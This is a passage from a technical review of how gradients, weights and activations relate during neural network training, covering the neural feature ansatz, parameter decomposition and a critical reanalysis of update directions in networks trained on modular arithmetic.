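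| Model | Before training | Full training | Extended from early steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% |

Extending the line also continued to improve the models. The 4-billion-parameter model's predicted weights scored 79.6% at step 100 and 85.6% at step 500. If training were a random walk, its early direction wouldn't help predict how to improve the model later. A simpler method, which drew a line through two checkpoints without finding a component, also came close to full training, scoring 70.4%, 82.8% and 87.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from continuing in the same general direction.

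The direction eventually stops being useful. Using the first 50 steps to predict step 1,000 reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 22.7%, far below its score before training, while using the first 125 steps gave 85.6%. The 4-billion-parameter model did better with fewer steps, scoring 78.3% with 50 and 50.9% with 125.

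## What activations share with gradients and weights, and what they miss

Activations are in a different space from gradients and weights, so comparing them takes an extra step. For a single weight matrix, a short identity relates activations to the gradient and, under some conditions, to the weights.

### The gradient as error times activation

A linear layer multiplies its input activations $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $z = Wa$. Let $\delta$ be the slopes of the loss with respect to the entries of $z$, which standard software finds by working backwards from the loss. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only by multiplying $a_j$ and adding the result to $z_i$, so its slope is $\delta_i a_j$. For the whole matrix,

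$$\nabla_W \ell = \delta\, a^\top .$$

For a single input vector, the gradient of a layer's weight matrix is an outer product, a multiplication table with the backpropagated error $\delta$ down the side and the activations $a$ along the top. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) states this as a lemma. When a layer uses the same weights at many positions in a text, as a transformer does, the gradient is the sum of these products over the positions.

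Here is an original two-by-two example, with half the squared error as the loss and $(3, 4)$ as the right output:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad a = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}, \quad z = \begin{pmatrix}4\\2\end{pmatrix}, \quad \delta = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-2\end{pmatrix}, \quad \nabla_W \ell = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\-2&-4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows of the gradient are multiples of $a$. If every input to the layer lies along $(1, 2)$, gradient descent cannot change the layer's response to the perpendicular direction $(2, -1)$, which stays at its initial value of $(3, -1)$. In general, the rows of any gradient lie in the span of the layer's activations, which is the set of all sums of their multiples. The weights can also contain directions left over from initialisation, which only weight decay removes.

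Adam does not follow this rule. Its first step depends only on the signs of the gradient, so the step is $-\eta\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}$, with rows along $(1, 1)$. This step changes the layer's response to $(2, -1)$ by $(-\eta, \eta)$, although the layer has never received an input in that direction. An AdamW update can therefore contain input directions in which there were no activations. The update also pairs input directions with output directions. Researchers who looked for leading update directions directly in the activations have not found them.

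The identity also shows how activations can mislead. For two examples, the cosine similarity of the gradients is the product of two others:

$$\cos(\nabla_W\ell, \nabla_W\ell') = \cos(\delta, \delta')\,\cos(a, a').$$

If two examples have activations with a cosine of 0.9 and opposite errors, their gradients have a cosine of −0.9. An analysis of the activations would group the examples together, even though training on them pushes the weights in nearly opposite directions. When *The Geometry of Updates* compares whole datasets instead of single examples, a third term appears, because certain activations tend to occur with certain errors.

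Backpropagation also gives the slopes of the loss with respect to the input activations, $W^\top\delta$. In the example these are $(2, -1)$, perpendicular to the activation $(1, 2)$. The loss there is most sensitive to an input direction that the layer never receives, and a gradient step on the weights doesn't change the layer's response to that direction. Two accounts of feature learning propose that training removes such mismatches.

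### The neural feature ansatz

An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that in each layer of a trained network

$$W^\top W \;\propto\; \frac1n\sum_{p=1}^n \nabla f(h_p)\,\nabla f(h_p)^\top .$$

Here $h_p$ is the layer's input for example $p$, $\nabla f$ is the vector of slopes of the network's output with respect to that input, and $\propto$ means equal up to a constant factor. The right side is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. For a direction $v$ of length 1, $v^\top W^\top W v = \lVert Wv\rVert^2$ measures how strongly the layer responds to $v$. Replacing $W^\top W$ with the AGOP gives the average squared rate at which the output changes along $v$. The ansatz therefore predicts that a layer responds most strongly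 to the directions along which the output changes most.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks and found a median correlation above 0.85 between the two matrices. For the first layer of networks trained on photographs of faces, the correlation was between 0.970 and 0.998 on four tasks. The matrices also revealed an unintended shortcut in a network trained to recognise lipstick, which relied mostly on the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips lowered its accuracy by 3.7%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2%.

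On the 121 tasks, however, they subtracted the starting weights before computing $W^\top W$, so the left side describes the change in the weights rather than the weights themselves. They also started the first layer close to zero. These results support a claim about what training added, but they do not show how well the full weights of an ordinary network would fit.

Later versions of the ansatz raise the AGOP to a power. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses a power of 1/2 for networks with one hidden layer that learn modular arithmetic. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that the right power for a network of $L$ linear layers is $1/L$, if training takes very small steps and neighbouring layers start out balanced.

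An original example shows what balance means. Suppose two linear layers both have weights $\mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$, a matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Together they multiply the input by $\mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$. The AGOP is $\mathrm{diag}(81, 1)$, and its square root equals $W_1^\top W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$, as the theorem states. If the first layer is the identity matrix and the second is $\mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$, the network's outputs and AGOP stay the same, but $W_1^\top W_1$ is the identity and the ansatz fails. Weight decay favours the balanced version, whose squared weights sum to 20 rather than 84. Tansley and colleagues prove that with weight decay, the mismatch shrinks exponentially during training.

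They also give a ReLU network that never satisfies the ansatz. It computes $\max(x_1, 0) + \max(x_2, 0)$, and its inputs fall equally often in each of the four quadrants. Then

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{AGOP} = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and no power of the second matrix is proportional to the first. Yet the Pearson correlation between their entries, the measure that Radhakrishnan and colleagues used, is exactly 1. This check is original. The correlation ignores any constant added to every entry, and $(2, 1, 1, 2)$ is just $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ plus 1. The problem is smaller in matrices whose entries average close to zero, but a cosine similarity would avoid it.

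### An exact relation at the end of training

Weight decay makes an exact relation possible. Suppose training includes L2 regularization of strength $\lambda$ and stops where the total slope is zero. The gradient of the loss and the decay term then cancel, and the outer-product identity gives

$$\lambda W = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \delta_i\, h_i^\top .$$

The finished weights are a sum of errors times activations, with no term left over from the initialisation. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) multiplies both sides of this equation by $W^\top$ to get a formula for $W^\top W$ with no exponent to choose. In five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, this formula generally matched the weights better than the neural feature ansatz did. The derivation doesn't hold exactly for AdamW, which converges where weight decay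 cancels the rescaled step instead of the gradient.

They also built a task on which the ansatz fails badly. The right answer is $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, and all but about one in 100,000 inputs are $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. At that input the output doesn't respond to small changes in $x_3$ or $x_4$, so the AGOP lies almost entirely in $x_1$ and $x_2$. But the network needs large weights on $x_3$ and $x_4$ to get the rare inputs right. The cosine similarity with $W^\top W$ was below 0.068 for the AGOP and 0.994 for the new formula. An original calculation shows that whether the first principal component of the inputs picks out $x_3$ and $x_4$ depends on centring. Without centring, it points almost exactly along the common input, $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. With centring, nearly all the variation comes from the rare inputs, whose four entries are each 0, 1 or 2 at random, and the first component points along $(0,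 0, 1, 1)$.

The exact relation is less useful for studying when a network learns something. Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that its correlation with the weights stayed low for most of training and rose sharply near the end.

The AGOP can drive learning as well as describe it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used it to improve a kernel machine, a model that makes predictions from the similarity between examples and normally learns no features. They fitted the model, used its AGOP to reweight the inputs, and repeated both steps. Boix-Adsera and colleagues ran this procedure on addition modulo 61, once with the AGOP and once with their own formula in its place. Both versions reached 100% accuracy on unseen questions after a delay, as in grokking, but they learned different feature matrices from the same training questions. Several different bases may therefore be good enough to solve the same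 task.

*Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) shows that the correlation in the ansatz is equivalent to an alignment between the weights and a set of slopes at each layer, and that SGD's weight updates drive this alignment. Changing the optimizer might therefore change the result. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, Kumar (2026) used an exact form of the Muon optimizer to train small networks to imitate a teacher network whose output depends on only a few input directions. In all 33 configurations, the leading AGOP directions matched the teacher's or kept moving towards them while the loss oscillated for thousands of steps. The weights did not always concentrate in those directions. Kumar notes that this doesn't refute the ansatz, which compares the weights with the network's own AGOP and not with the teacher. But someone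 who analysed only the size of the weights could miss what the network had learned.

### The canonical representation hypothesis

The ansatz leaves out the activations. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, add them. For a layer $h_b = W h_a$, let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the slopes of the loss with respect to $h_a$ and $h_b$, with the signs reversed. Averaging over the training examples gives three matrices for each side of the layer:

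| | Activations | Slopes of the loss | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input side | $\mathbb{E}[h_a h_a^\top]$ | $\mathbb{E}[g_a g_a^\top]$ | $W^\top W$ |
| Output side | $\mathbb{E}[h_b h_b^\top]$ | $\mathbb{E}[g_b g_b^\top]$ | $W W^\top$ |

The canonical representation hypothesis is that, after training, the three matrices in each row are proportional to one another. If it held exactly, a researcher would find the same directions in the activations, the weights and these slopes. The gradient would still not be interchangeable with them, because when training without weight decay reaches a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero even though the slopes for individual examples can still vary.

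The argument for the hypothesis starts from the outer-product identity, by which a gradient step on one example changes $W$ by $\eta\, g_b h_a^\top$. This moves the layer's output for that example by $\eta\lVert h_a\rVert^2 g_b$. In the two-by-two example with $\eta = 0.1$, the output moves by $0.1 \times 5 \times (-1, 2) = (-0.5, 1)$, from $(4, 2)$ to $(3.5, 3)$. Noise in the steps spreads the activations along the slopes, while weight decay shrinks them. When these two effects balance, the activations vary most in the directions where the slopes vary most.

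Ziyin and colleagues prove this under strong assumptions. The activations must have nearly the same length for every example, and so must the slopes. Several averages must have stopped changing, and the weights must be at a local minimum.

*Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning* (2025) reports that the learning signal looked more Hebbian as weight decay increased and less so as the experimenters added noise to the parameters. A Hebbian update strengthens connections between units that are active together. The result fits the idea of a balance, because decay shrinks the weights and the gradient has to enlarge them at equilibrium. Noise has the opposite effect.

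The hypothesis fits some layers well. In the last layers of a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, the correlations passed 0.7 early in training and kept rising. In a transformer with about 100 million parameters, the alignment between the attention heads' activations and slopes exceeded a random baseline of about 0.14. In a network trained without labels, the alignment was strong in the fully connected layers and weaker in the convolutional ones. Ziyin and colleagues scaled each vector to length 1 and subtracted the average before comparing, because this gave the strongest alignment in their early trials. The outer-product identity uses raw activations, so good agreement after this processing doesn't guarantee that the gradient's leading directions match.

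Ziyin and colleagues expect the hypothesis to fail in many layers. All six relations can hold at once only if the updates stop varying, which never happens with small-batch SGD. The alignment is weaker in early layers, and only some of the relations hold when weight decay is small.

As a fallback, they propose that the matrices are powers of one another. In the transformer, the activation variances were roughly proportional to the cube of the slope variances in the first layer, to their square in the second, and to the slope variances themselves after that. Even if activations and slopes share the same directions, a power relation can change how many of those directions seem to matter. Suppose two directions have slope variances in the ratio 2 to 1, so that the first holds 67% of the total. Cubing gives 8 to 1, so the first direction holds 89% of the activations' variance.

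Their version also avoids a problem with units in the original ansatz. Multiplying one of a network's outputs by ten and undoing this inside the loss changes the AGOP, but not the training problem or the slopes of the loss. However, in tests by Boix-Adsera and colleagues, a version of the ansatz based on these slopes generally matched the weights less well than their own formula.

### When a linear probe misses information

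The usual test, a linear probe, can fail to detect a quantity that the activations contain. It tries to predict the quantity from a weighted sum of the activations, and $R^2$ is the share of the quantity's variation that the probe explains. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu used a linear probe to read the number of open brackets from the bracket networks. Its $R^2$ fell from 0.98 at grokking to 0.86 late in training because the encoding had changed, not because the information was lost. A nonlinear probe with a single hidden layer of 64 units still reached 0.99 on the same activations.

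For example, suppose a network first stores the depth $d$ as a number and later stores $d^2$. If all depths from 0 to 12 are equally common, the variance of $d$ is 14, the variance of $d^2$ is 2,170, and their covariance is 168. The linear probe's $R^2$ falls from 1 to $168^2/(14 \times 2{,}170) = 0.93$, even though the square root of the stored value still gives the depth exactly.

When Xu continued training a grokked bracket network, the linear probe's fit depended on the strength of weight decay:

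| Weight decay | Linear probe's $R^2$ | Length of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.987 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.898 | 17.7 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.851 | 15.3 |
| 2 | 0.709 | 14.3 |

The nonlinear probe's score stayed at 0.99 throughout, and accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that weight decay caused the change in encoding, at least in networks of this size. Xu suggests using strong decay until a network groks and then reducing it to make the activations easier to read.

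A quadratic probe scored only 0.59, but this doesn't establish Xu's conclusion that the new encoding isn't polynomial. A quadratic probe that includes the linear terms can fit its training data at least as well as a linear probe, so a lower score on new data would point to overfitting. With 128 activations, the quadratic probe has to fit coefficients for $128 \times 129/2 = 8{,}256$ squares and products. The nonlinear probe's success is also limited evidence about the encoding, because a probe with its own hidden layer can do part of the calculation itself.

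A network's activations can be low-dimensional and easy to read with a linear probe even if the network doesn't generalise. A bracket network that had only memorised its training data, and failed on unseen sequences, scored 0.95 with a linear probe, compared with 0.71 for a grokked one. Its first principal component accounted for 81% of the variation between depths, compared with 34% for the grokked network.

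### Neurons found through training data

Recording the training process can reveal neurons that searching the activations misses. In an early experiment with three-layer language models, the experimenters separately saved the parameter change caused by each training example. They kept the 1,000 largest changes at each step and looked for words that were unusually common in the examples that caused them.

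One neuron in the last layer changed sharply on examples containing the word "war". To test the link, the experimenters set the neuron to zero. Among the cases where the model predicted "war" before or after they did so, the prediction flipped in 56%. The neuron's activations did not reveal this link, since it was among neither the most nor the least active neurons on that word.

The outer-product identity may explain this. The gradient for a neuron's incoming weights is its error slope times the activations of the layer below, so it can be large even if the neuron's own activation is unremarkable. But the experimenters searched the activations only for extreme values, and a better search might have found the neuron. The gradient method also needed a separate gradient for each example, because gradients for whole batches were too noisy. It linked specific words to only 23 neurons, about 2%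 of those in the feed-forward layers, and had little success with early layers or attention.

### Decomposing parameters instead of activations

Sparse autoencoders are the most popular way to look for features in activations. They build a large dictionary of directions and reconstruct each activation vector from a few of them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a dictionary shows what a network represents but not which weights compute it. The reconstructions contain errors, and a larger dictionary tends to split each feature into narrower ones, so the list of features depends on the dictionary's size. Because gradient descent changes the weights, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues propose looking for the network's mechanisms there.

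Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits the weights into components that add up to the original network. It trains these components so that each is as simple as possible and any one input needs as few of them as possible. Tests used toy networks whose correct components were already known, including one that computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons. In that network, the method found a component for each function, though some components also handled part of a second one.

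Every component was as large as the whole network, so the method was too computationally demanding for bigger models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) is less demanding because it splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, $uv^\top$, which have the same form as the gradient for a single example. Braun and colleagues expect $v$ to align with the layer's activations and $u$ with the slopes of the output. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) contrasts this approach with local loss landscape decomposition, which reconstructs the gradients for individual examples instead of the weights.

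The largest test so far used a language model with 67 million parameters. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split its weights into about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were needed at each position in a text. During training, an adversarial search varied how much of the unneeded pieces was removed, to find the amounts that did the most damage. The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts unseen text, and how much of the original training run would have given the same loss.

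| What the model uses | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces and random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only, with different cutoffs | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

Using only the needed pieces therefore loses most of what the model gained in the last nine tenths of its training. The decomposition also withstood only a short adversarial search. The KL divergence from the original model, which measures how much the predicted probabilities differ, was 0.8 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. This is a large gap, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable.

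Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parameter pieces with transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate a layer's computation. With each method's standard training objective, the parameter pieces gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the objectives matched, so it came at least partly from how the methods were trained, not from the choice of parameters over activations. The evidence on feature splitting is stronger. When the number of available pieces increased eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of features the transcoders used grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

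*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) further reduces the computation needed by decomposing only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of examples. This could make it practical to follow one behaviour across several training checkpoints.

The main reply in defence of activation features is that weights alone don't determine a decomposition. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out that a weight matrix can be split in many ways, and that only the activations show which parts the model really uses. The identity matrix is the simplest case, and this example is original:

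$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first split needs only one piece per input if the inputs lie along the two axes, and the second does if they lie along the diagonals. The paper therefore decomposes activations and weights together, so that each piece of the weights maps some activation features to others.

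This objection applies less to the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, which already uses data to decide which pieces are necessary for each input. It applies fully to a singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, or of the matrix's change during training, because that calculation uses no inputs.

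## Update directions described by which inputs they affect

In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu describes each leading update direction by the inputs it affects. Xu also looked for the directions in the network's attention heads, activations and sparse features, and found no clear pattern in any of them. The networks are transformers with about 290,000 parameters that learned arithmetic modulo 97, and the directions come from windows of 20 updates to their 131,072 attention weights.

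### Heads, activations and sparse features

If a direction belonged to one attention head, most of its squared length would be in that head's weights. The largest share was about 0.14, close to the 0.125 that an even spread over the eight heads would give. However, Xu's formula also divides each head into four matrices, making 32 blocks, and an even spread over those would give each block 0.031. If the 0.14 refers to one of these blocks, the directions are less evenly spread than Xu suggests, though still far from belonging to a single head.

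Moving the weights along a direction changed the activations in about 40 effective dimensions out of 128. Xu then trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features and listed the 20 features that each direction affected most. The overlap between two lists (shared features divided by all distinct features in the two) ranged from 0.25 for addition to 0.60 for subtraction.

The leading directions shared no more features than random directions in the weights did. When Xu used random directions, the average overlap between the feature lists was 0.30 to 0.83, depending on the task. An overlap of 0.25, which means that the lists share eight features, is therefore not strong evidence of a shared role, even though two random lists would have an overlap of only 0.02.

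### Measuring the response to a nudge

Xu's alternative is to move the attention weights along a direction $v$ by 0.5% of their length and record how much the activations $h$ change for each input pair:

$$f(a,b) = \lVert h(a,b;\theta+\varepsilon v) - h(a,b;\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

For addition, Xu averages $f$ over the 97 pairs that have the same sum, which leaves 97 numbers, one for each possible answer. A Fourier transform writes these numbers as a combination of waves that complete 1, 2, and so on up to 48 cycles. The concentration is the strongest wave's share of the total power:

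$$F = \max_\omega \frac{|\hat f(\omega)|^2}{\sum_{\omega'} |\hat f(\omega')|^2}.$$

A pure wave has a concentration of 1. The coupling ratio measures how much a direction affects a network, while concentration describes how the effect varies across inputs. Xu calls a direction with a structured pattern a functional mode.

### Addition

| Direction | Strongest frequency | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
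| $v_1$ | 26 | 0.33 |
| $v_2$ | 26 | 0.16 |
| $v_3$ | 25 | 0.40 |
| $v_4$ (below the leading group) | 8 | 0.18 |
| $v_5$ (below the leading group) | 26 | 0.12 |

Xu compares these values with a baseline of 0.021, so 0.40 is 19 times as high. But 0.021 is the average share of a frequency, and $F$ is the largest of 48 shares. For 97 independent random numbers, an original calculation gives an expected largest share of

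$$\frac{1}{48}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{48}\right) = 0.093 .$$

The value of 0.40 is about four times this. The probability that random numbers would reach it is about $48 \times 0.6^{47} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9}$, so the pattern is not due to chance.

The evidence that the leading directions are special is weaker. Their concentration averages 0.29, compared with 0.18 for the lesser directions, but $v_2$ scores below $v_4$. A network that has learned addition represents numbers as waves, so its activations may respond in waves whichever way the weights move. Measuring random weight directions would test this, as it did for the sparse features, but Xu doesn't report their concentration.

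Xu also treats frequencies 25 and 26 as a single mode because they are neighbours, but neighbouring frequencies have no special relationship in modular addition. If we relabel every number by multiplying it by 73 modulo 97, addition works as before, but frequencies 25 and 26 become 3 and 7. The three leading directions therefore have two different peak frequencies.

These frequencies may also differ from the ones the network computes with. Because $f$ is a squared length, a change in activations that follows a wave with 13 cycles produces a pattern with 26. Xu cites a frequency of 25 from Nanda and colleagues as a match, but that frequency comes from work on addition modulo 113, and the frequencies a network uses vary with the random seed. A better check would compare each direction's peak with the frequencies in the same network's weights.

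### Multiplication and the discrete logarithm

Ordinary logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and discrete logarithms do the same for remainders. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 go through every nonzero remainder before repeating: 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. The discrete logarithm of a remainder is the exponent on 3 that produces it.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

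The logarithms of 4 and 5 add up to 9. The powers repeat after six steps, so 9 is equivalent to 3, and the number with logarithm 3 is 6. This matches the remainder when 4 × 5 = 20 is divided by 7. A network could therefore multiply by relabelling the numbers and using the same rotations as for addition.

The order of the numbers determines whether a Fourier transform reveals such a pattern. As an original example, suppose a network's response is 1 above average for products with even logarithms and 1 below average for those with odd logarithms. In logarithm order, the differences from average are $1, -1, 1, -1, 1, -1$, and all the power is at one frequency. In numerical order, starting with an average response for a product of 0, they are $0, 1, 1, -1, 1, -1, -1$, and the power is split equally among the three frequencies. The same pattern spreads its power evenly in numerical order for any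 odd prime.

Xu found this contrast in the network trained on multiplication after grouping the input pairs by product. With the products in numerical order, $v_1$ had a concentration of 0.054, below the 0.093 expected from random numbers. Ordering them by discrete logarithm raised it to 0.32. Apart from products of 0, both orderings use the same averages. All three leading directions peaked at frequency 29, and their concentrations rose 2.7-fold on average. For addition, the same reordering reduced the concentrations to 0.2–0.3 times their previous values.

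Other researchers' work on trained weights supports this choice of order. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) reported that networks trained on multiplication modulo 97 use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) attributed this apparent use of every frequency to putting the inputs in numerical order. When the inputs to a network trained on multiplication modulo 113 were sorted by discrete logarithm instead, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of 512 neurons had more than 85% of their power at a single frequency, compared with none in numerical order. Nguyen found similar structure for ten primes and in about 80% of random seeds, although the frequencies changed.

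This is good evidence that networks learn multiplication through discrete logarithms. It doesn't show that the leading update directions are special, because a network whose neurons are nearly all periodic could respond periodically to almost any change in its weights.

### Subtraction and sums of squares

For subtraction, grouping pairs by $a-b$ did not distinguish the leading directions from the lesser ones, although it should work as well as grouping by sum does for addition, which uses the same arithmetic. Both sets of directions had an average concentration of about 0.16, which Xu reports as a negative result. Both averages are above the 0.093 expected from random numbers, which fits the idea that a network's periodic structure appears in every direction.

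Grouping input pairs by their difference may also hide part of the pattern. Furuta and colleagues found that subtraction networks represent numbers much as addition networks do, but treat the two inputs asymmetrically in later layers. If a nudge affects some values of $a$ more than others, regardless of $b$, averaging over all pairs with the same difference removes that effect. A Fourier transform over $a$ and $b$ separately would preserve it.

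For $a^2+b^2$, Xu tried five bases. One relies on the fact that $22^2$ leaves a remainder of −1 modulo 97, so that

$$a^2+b^2 \equiv (a+22b)(a-22b) \pmod{97},$$

which turns the task into a multiplication. None of the five gave a dominant frequency. Peak concentrations were about 0.10–0.15, similar to those of the lesser directions.

Xu then used the identity $a^2+b^2 = (a+b)^2-2ab$, which suggests that the network might combine addition with multiplication. Xu fitted a regression to predict the full change in activations from waves in the sum, waves in the discrete logarithm of the product, and products of the two. The table gives the share of variation explained.

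| Task | Both kinds of wave | With their products added |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.18–0.31 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Multiplication | 0.12–0.27 | 0.23–0.37 |
| $a^2+b^2$ | 0.03–0.04 | 0.15–0.16 |

The best description for $a^2+b^2$ therefore leaves 84% of the variation unexplained. The products added about 0.1 to the explained share for every task, including plain addition, which doesn't need them. Xu nonetheless argues that they help $a^2+b^2$ specifically, emphasising that they raised its share fourfold.

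The gain could come partly from overfitting. The regression uses at least $48 \times 48 = 2{,}304$ products of waves as features to fit $96^2 = 9{,}216$ pairs of nonzero inputs. An ordinary regression with that many unrelated features would explain 25% of the variance in pure noise. Xu used ridge regression, which reduces overfitting by penalising large coefficients, but doesn't report a score on held-out pairs.

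Training one network on addition, multiplication and $a^2+b^2$ together raised the concentration at frequency 26 for $a^2+b^2$ from 0.09 to 0.20. Because 26 was also the main frequency in the separate addition network, Xu concludes that the shared network reused part of its method for addition. Since frequencies vary between training runs, a stronger test would check whether the shared network itself used frequency 26 for addition.

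### Trying several bases

Xu chose each basis knowing the algebra of the task. With enough freedom to rearrange the inputs, anyone can find a wave in noise. In an example made for this report, sorting 97 random numbers between 0 and 1 from lowest to highest produces a nearly straight ramp, and the slowest wave holds about $6/\pi^2 = 61\%$ of the power. Arranging the same numbers so that they rise and then fall increases this to about $96/\pi^4 = 99\%$.

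The discrete logarithm is much less flexible because number theory fixes the order. Changing its base relabels the frequencies without changing the concentration, so it doesn't provide extra chances to find a pattern.

The Bonferroni correction guards against false positives by multiplying the probability of a chance result by the number of tests. If Xu had tried 1,000 bases on three directions, the corrected probability would still be about 0.000005 for addition's concentration of 0.40 and 0.002 for multiplication's 0.32. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for either result. For $a^2+b^2$, the highest concentration in 12 spectra of random numbers (three directions in each of four one-dimensional bases) would typically be about 0.13, so chance alone could explain the observed peaks of 0.10–0.15.

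These calculations assume independent random numbers. Shuffling the group averages many times and recalculating the concentration each time would avoid that assumption and directly test whether the chosen order matters.

An effect can survive correction for the number of tests even if the network would show it in any direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of methods for explaining neural networks, makes this distinction. In a language model with random weights, some principal components of the activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive. A correction for multiple tests should remove those correlations, but not other effects that are well above chance and still no larger than in a randomised network. For Xu's question, the corresponding controls are random weight directions in the trained network and leading update directions in networks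 that have only memorised.

Researchers could check the choice of basis on held-out data. Xu trained each task with three random seeds but published spectra from only one. Researchers could choose the basis on that seed and apply it unchanged to the other two. A successful replication would show a similarly high concentration, though not necessarily at the same frequency. Within each run, they could choose the strongest frequency using half of the pairs in each group and measure its share in the other half. This would remove the advantage of picking the peak, lowering the expected share for random numbers from 0.093 to 0.021.

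### Language, where no basis is given

Xu has located leading update directions in language models with 51 million and 124 million parameters, but has not described them by the inputs they affect. Xu writes on a research website that there may be no single privileged direction for natural language. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* calls it an open problem to find a basis for tasks where none is known.

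The result was limited even for the bracket task, which has an obvious variable, bracket depth (the number of open brackets). Xu grouped positions by depth, from 0 to 12, and found a concentration of 0.87 at the slowest frequency. A response that rose linearly with depth would score 0.62, so a high value mostly indicates that the response varies smoothly with depth. The measure again didn't distinguish the leading directions from the lesser ones.

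One alternative is to let the network supply the basis. Put the slopes of an output with respect to the weights in a matrix $J$, with one row per input. Singular value decomposition gives pairs of a weight direction $w_i$ and a pattern over inputs $u_i$, with singular value $\sigma_i$. A small move along $v$ changes the outputs by

$$Jv = \sum_i \sigma_i \langle w_i, v\rangle\, u_i .$$

The patterns $u_i$ are the eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) found, without assuming any waves in advance, that the leading eigenvectors matched the waves networks use for modular addition. In one network, however, the patterns for the separate inputs were present before training, and only the patterns for their sum emerged during grokking.

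In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, Lin compared these patterns with 14 grammatical features, such as whether the next word was a verb. For each feature, Lin chose the best pattern using half of 1,024 short passages and scored it on the other half, which avoids inflating the score by trying many candidates. The kernel's patterns did better than principal components of the activations on 13 of the 14 features. Lin didn't examine update directions. A study that does should include random directions for comparison, because the factor $\sigma_i$ gives more weight to the same patterns whatever the direction. A random direction has the same typical overlap with $w_1$ as with $w_2$, so if their singular values are 10 and 1, the first pattern gets about 99% of the two patterns' combined power.

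Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, estimate how much movement along one weight direction changes the loss on each example, then group examples whose losses change at similar times. This avoids a fixed basis over inputs. They use the directions of sharpest curvature at successive checkpoints rather than the leading update directions.

The first test used three-digit addition. In the purest group from the curvature directions, 97% of the examples involved carrying a digit, compared with 51% when examples were grouped by ordinary loss curves. Random directions reached 90%, so a recognisable group of inputs is weak evidence that a direction matters. Timing differed more, with 36% of groups from the curvature directions showing a sudden change after the overall loss had levelled off, compared with 3% from random directions.

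Kangaslahti and colleagues kept 26 directions in a language model with 40 million parameters. Of these, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. The researchers refined these descriptions by hand and report no comparison with random directions for language. They chose the curvature directions over several other options because those directions worked best on arithmetic, so the arithmetic scores may be slightly too high.

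*Mode Dynamics* provides the most careful test of update directions in a language model. It divides the training path of Pythia-70M into 50 directions, ranks them by their effect on the outputs for 128 validation passages, and evaluates them on 128 held-out test passages, with the settings fixed in advance. The top 20 directions reproduced 97% of the variation in how the outputs changed during training. But the reconstruction never predicted the same next word as the trained model, because that prediction depends only on which of about 50,000 scores is highest.

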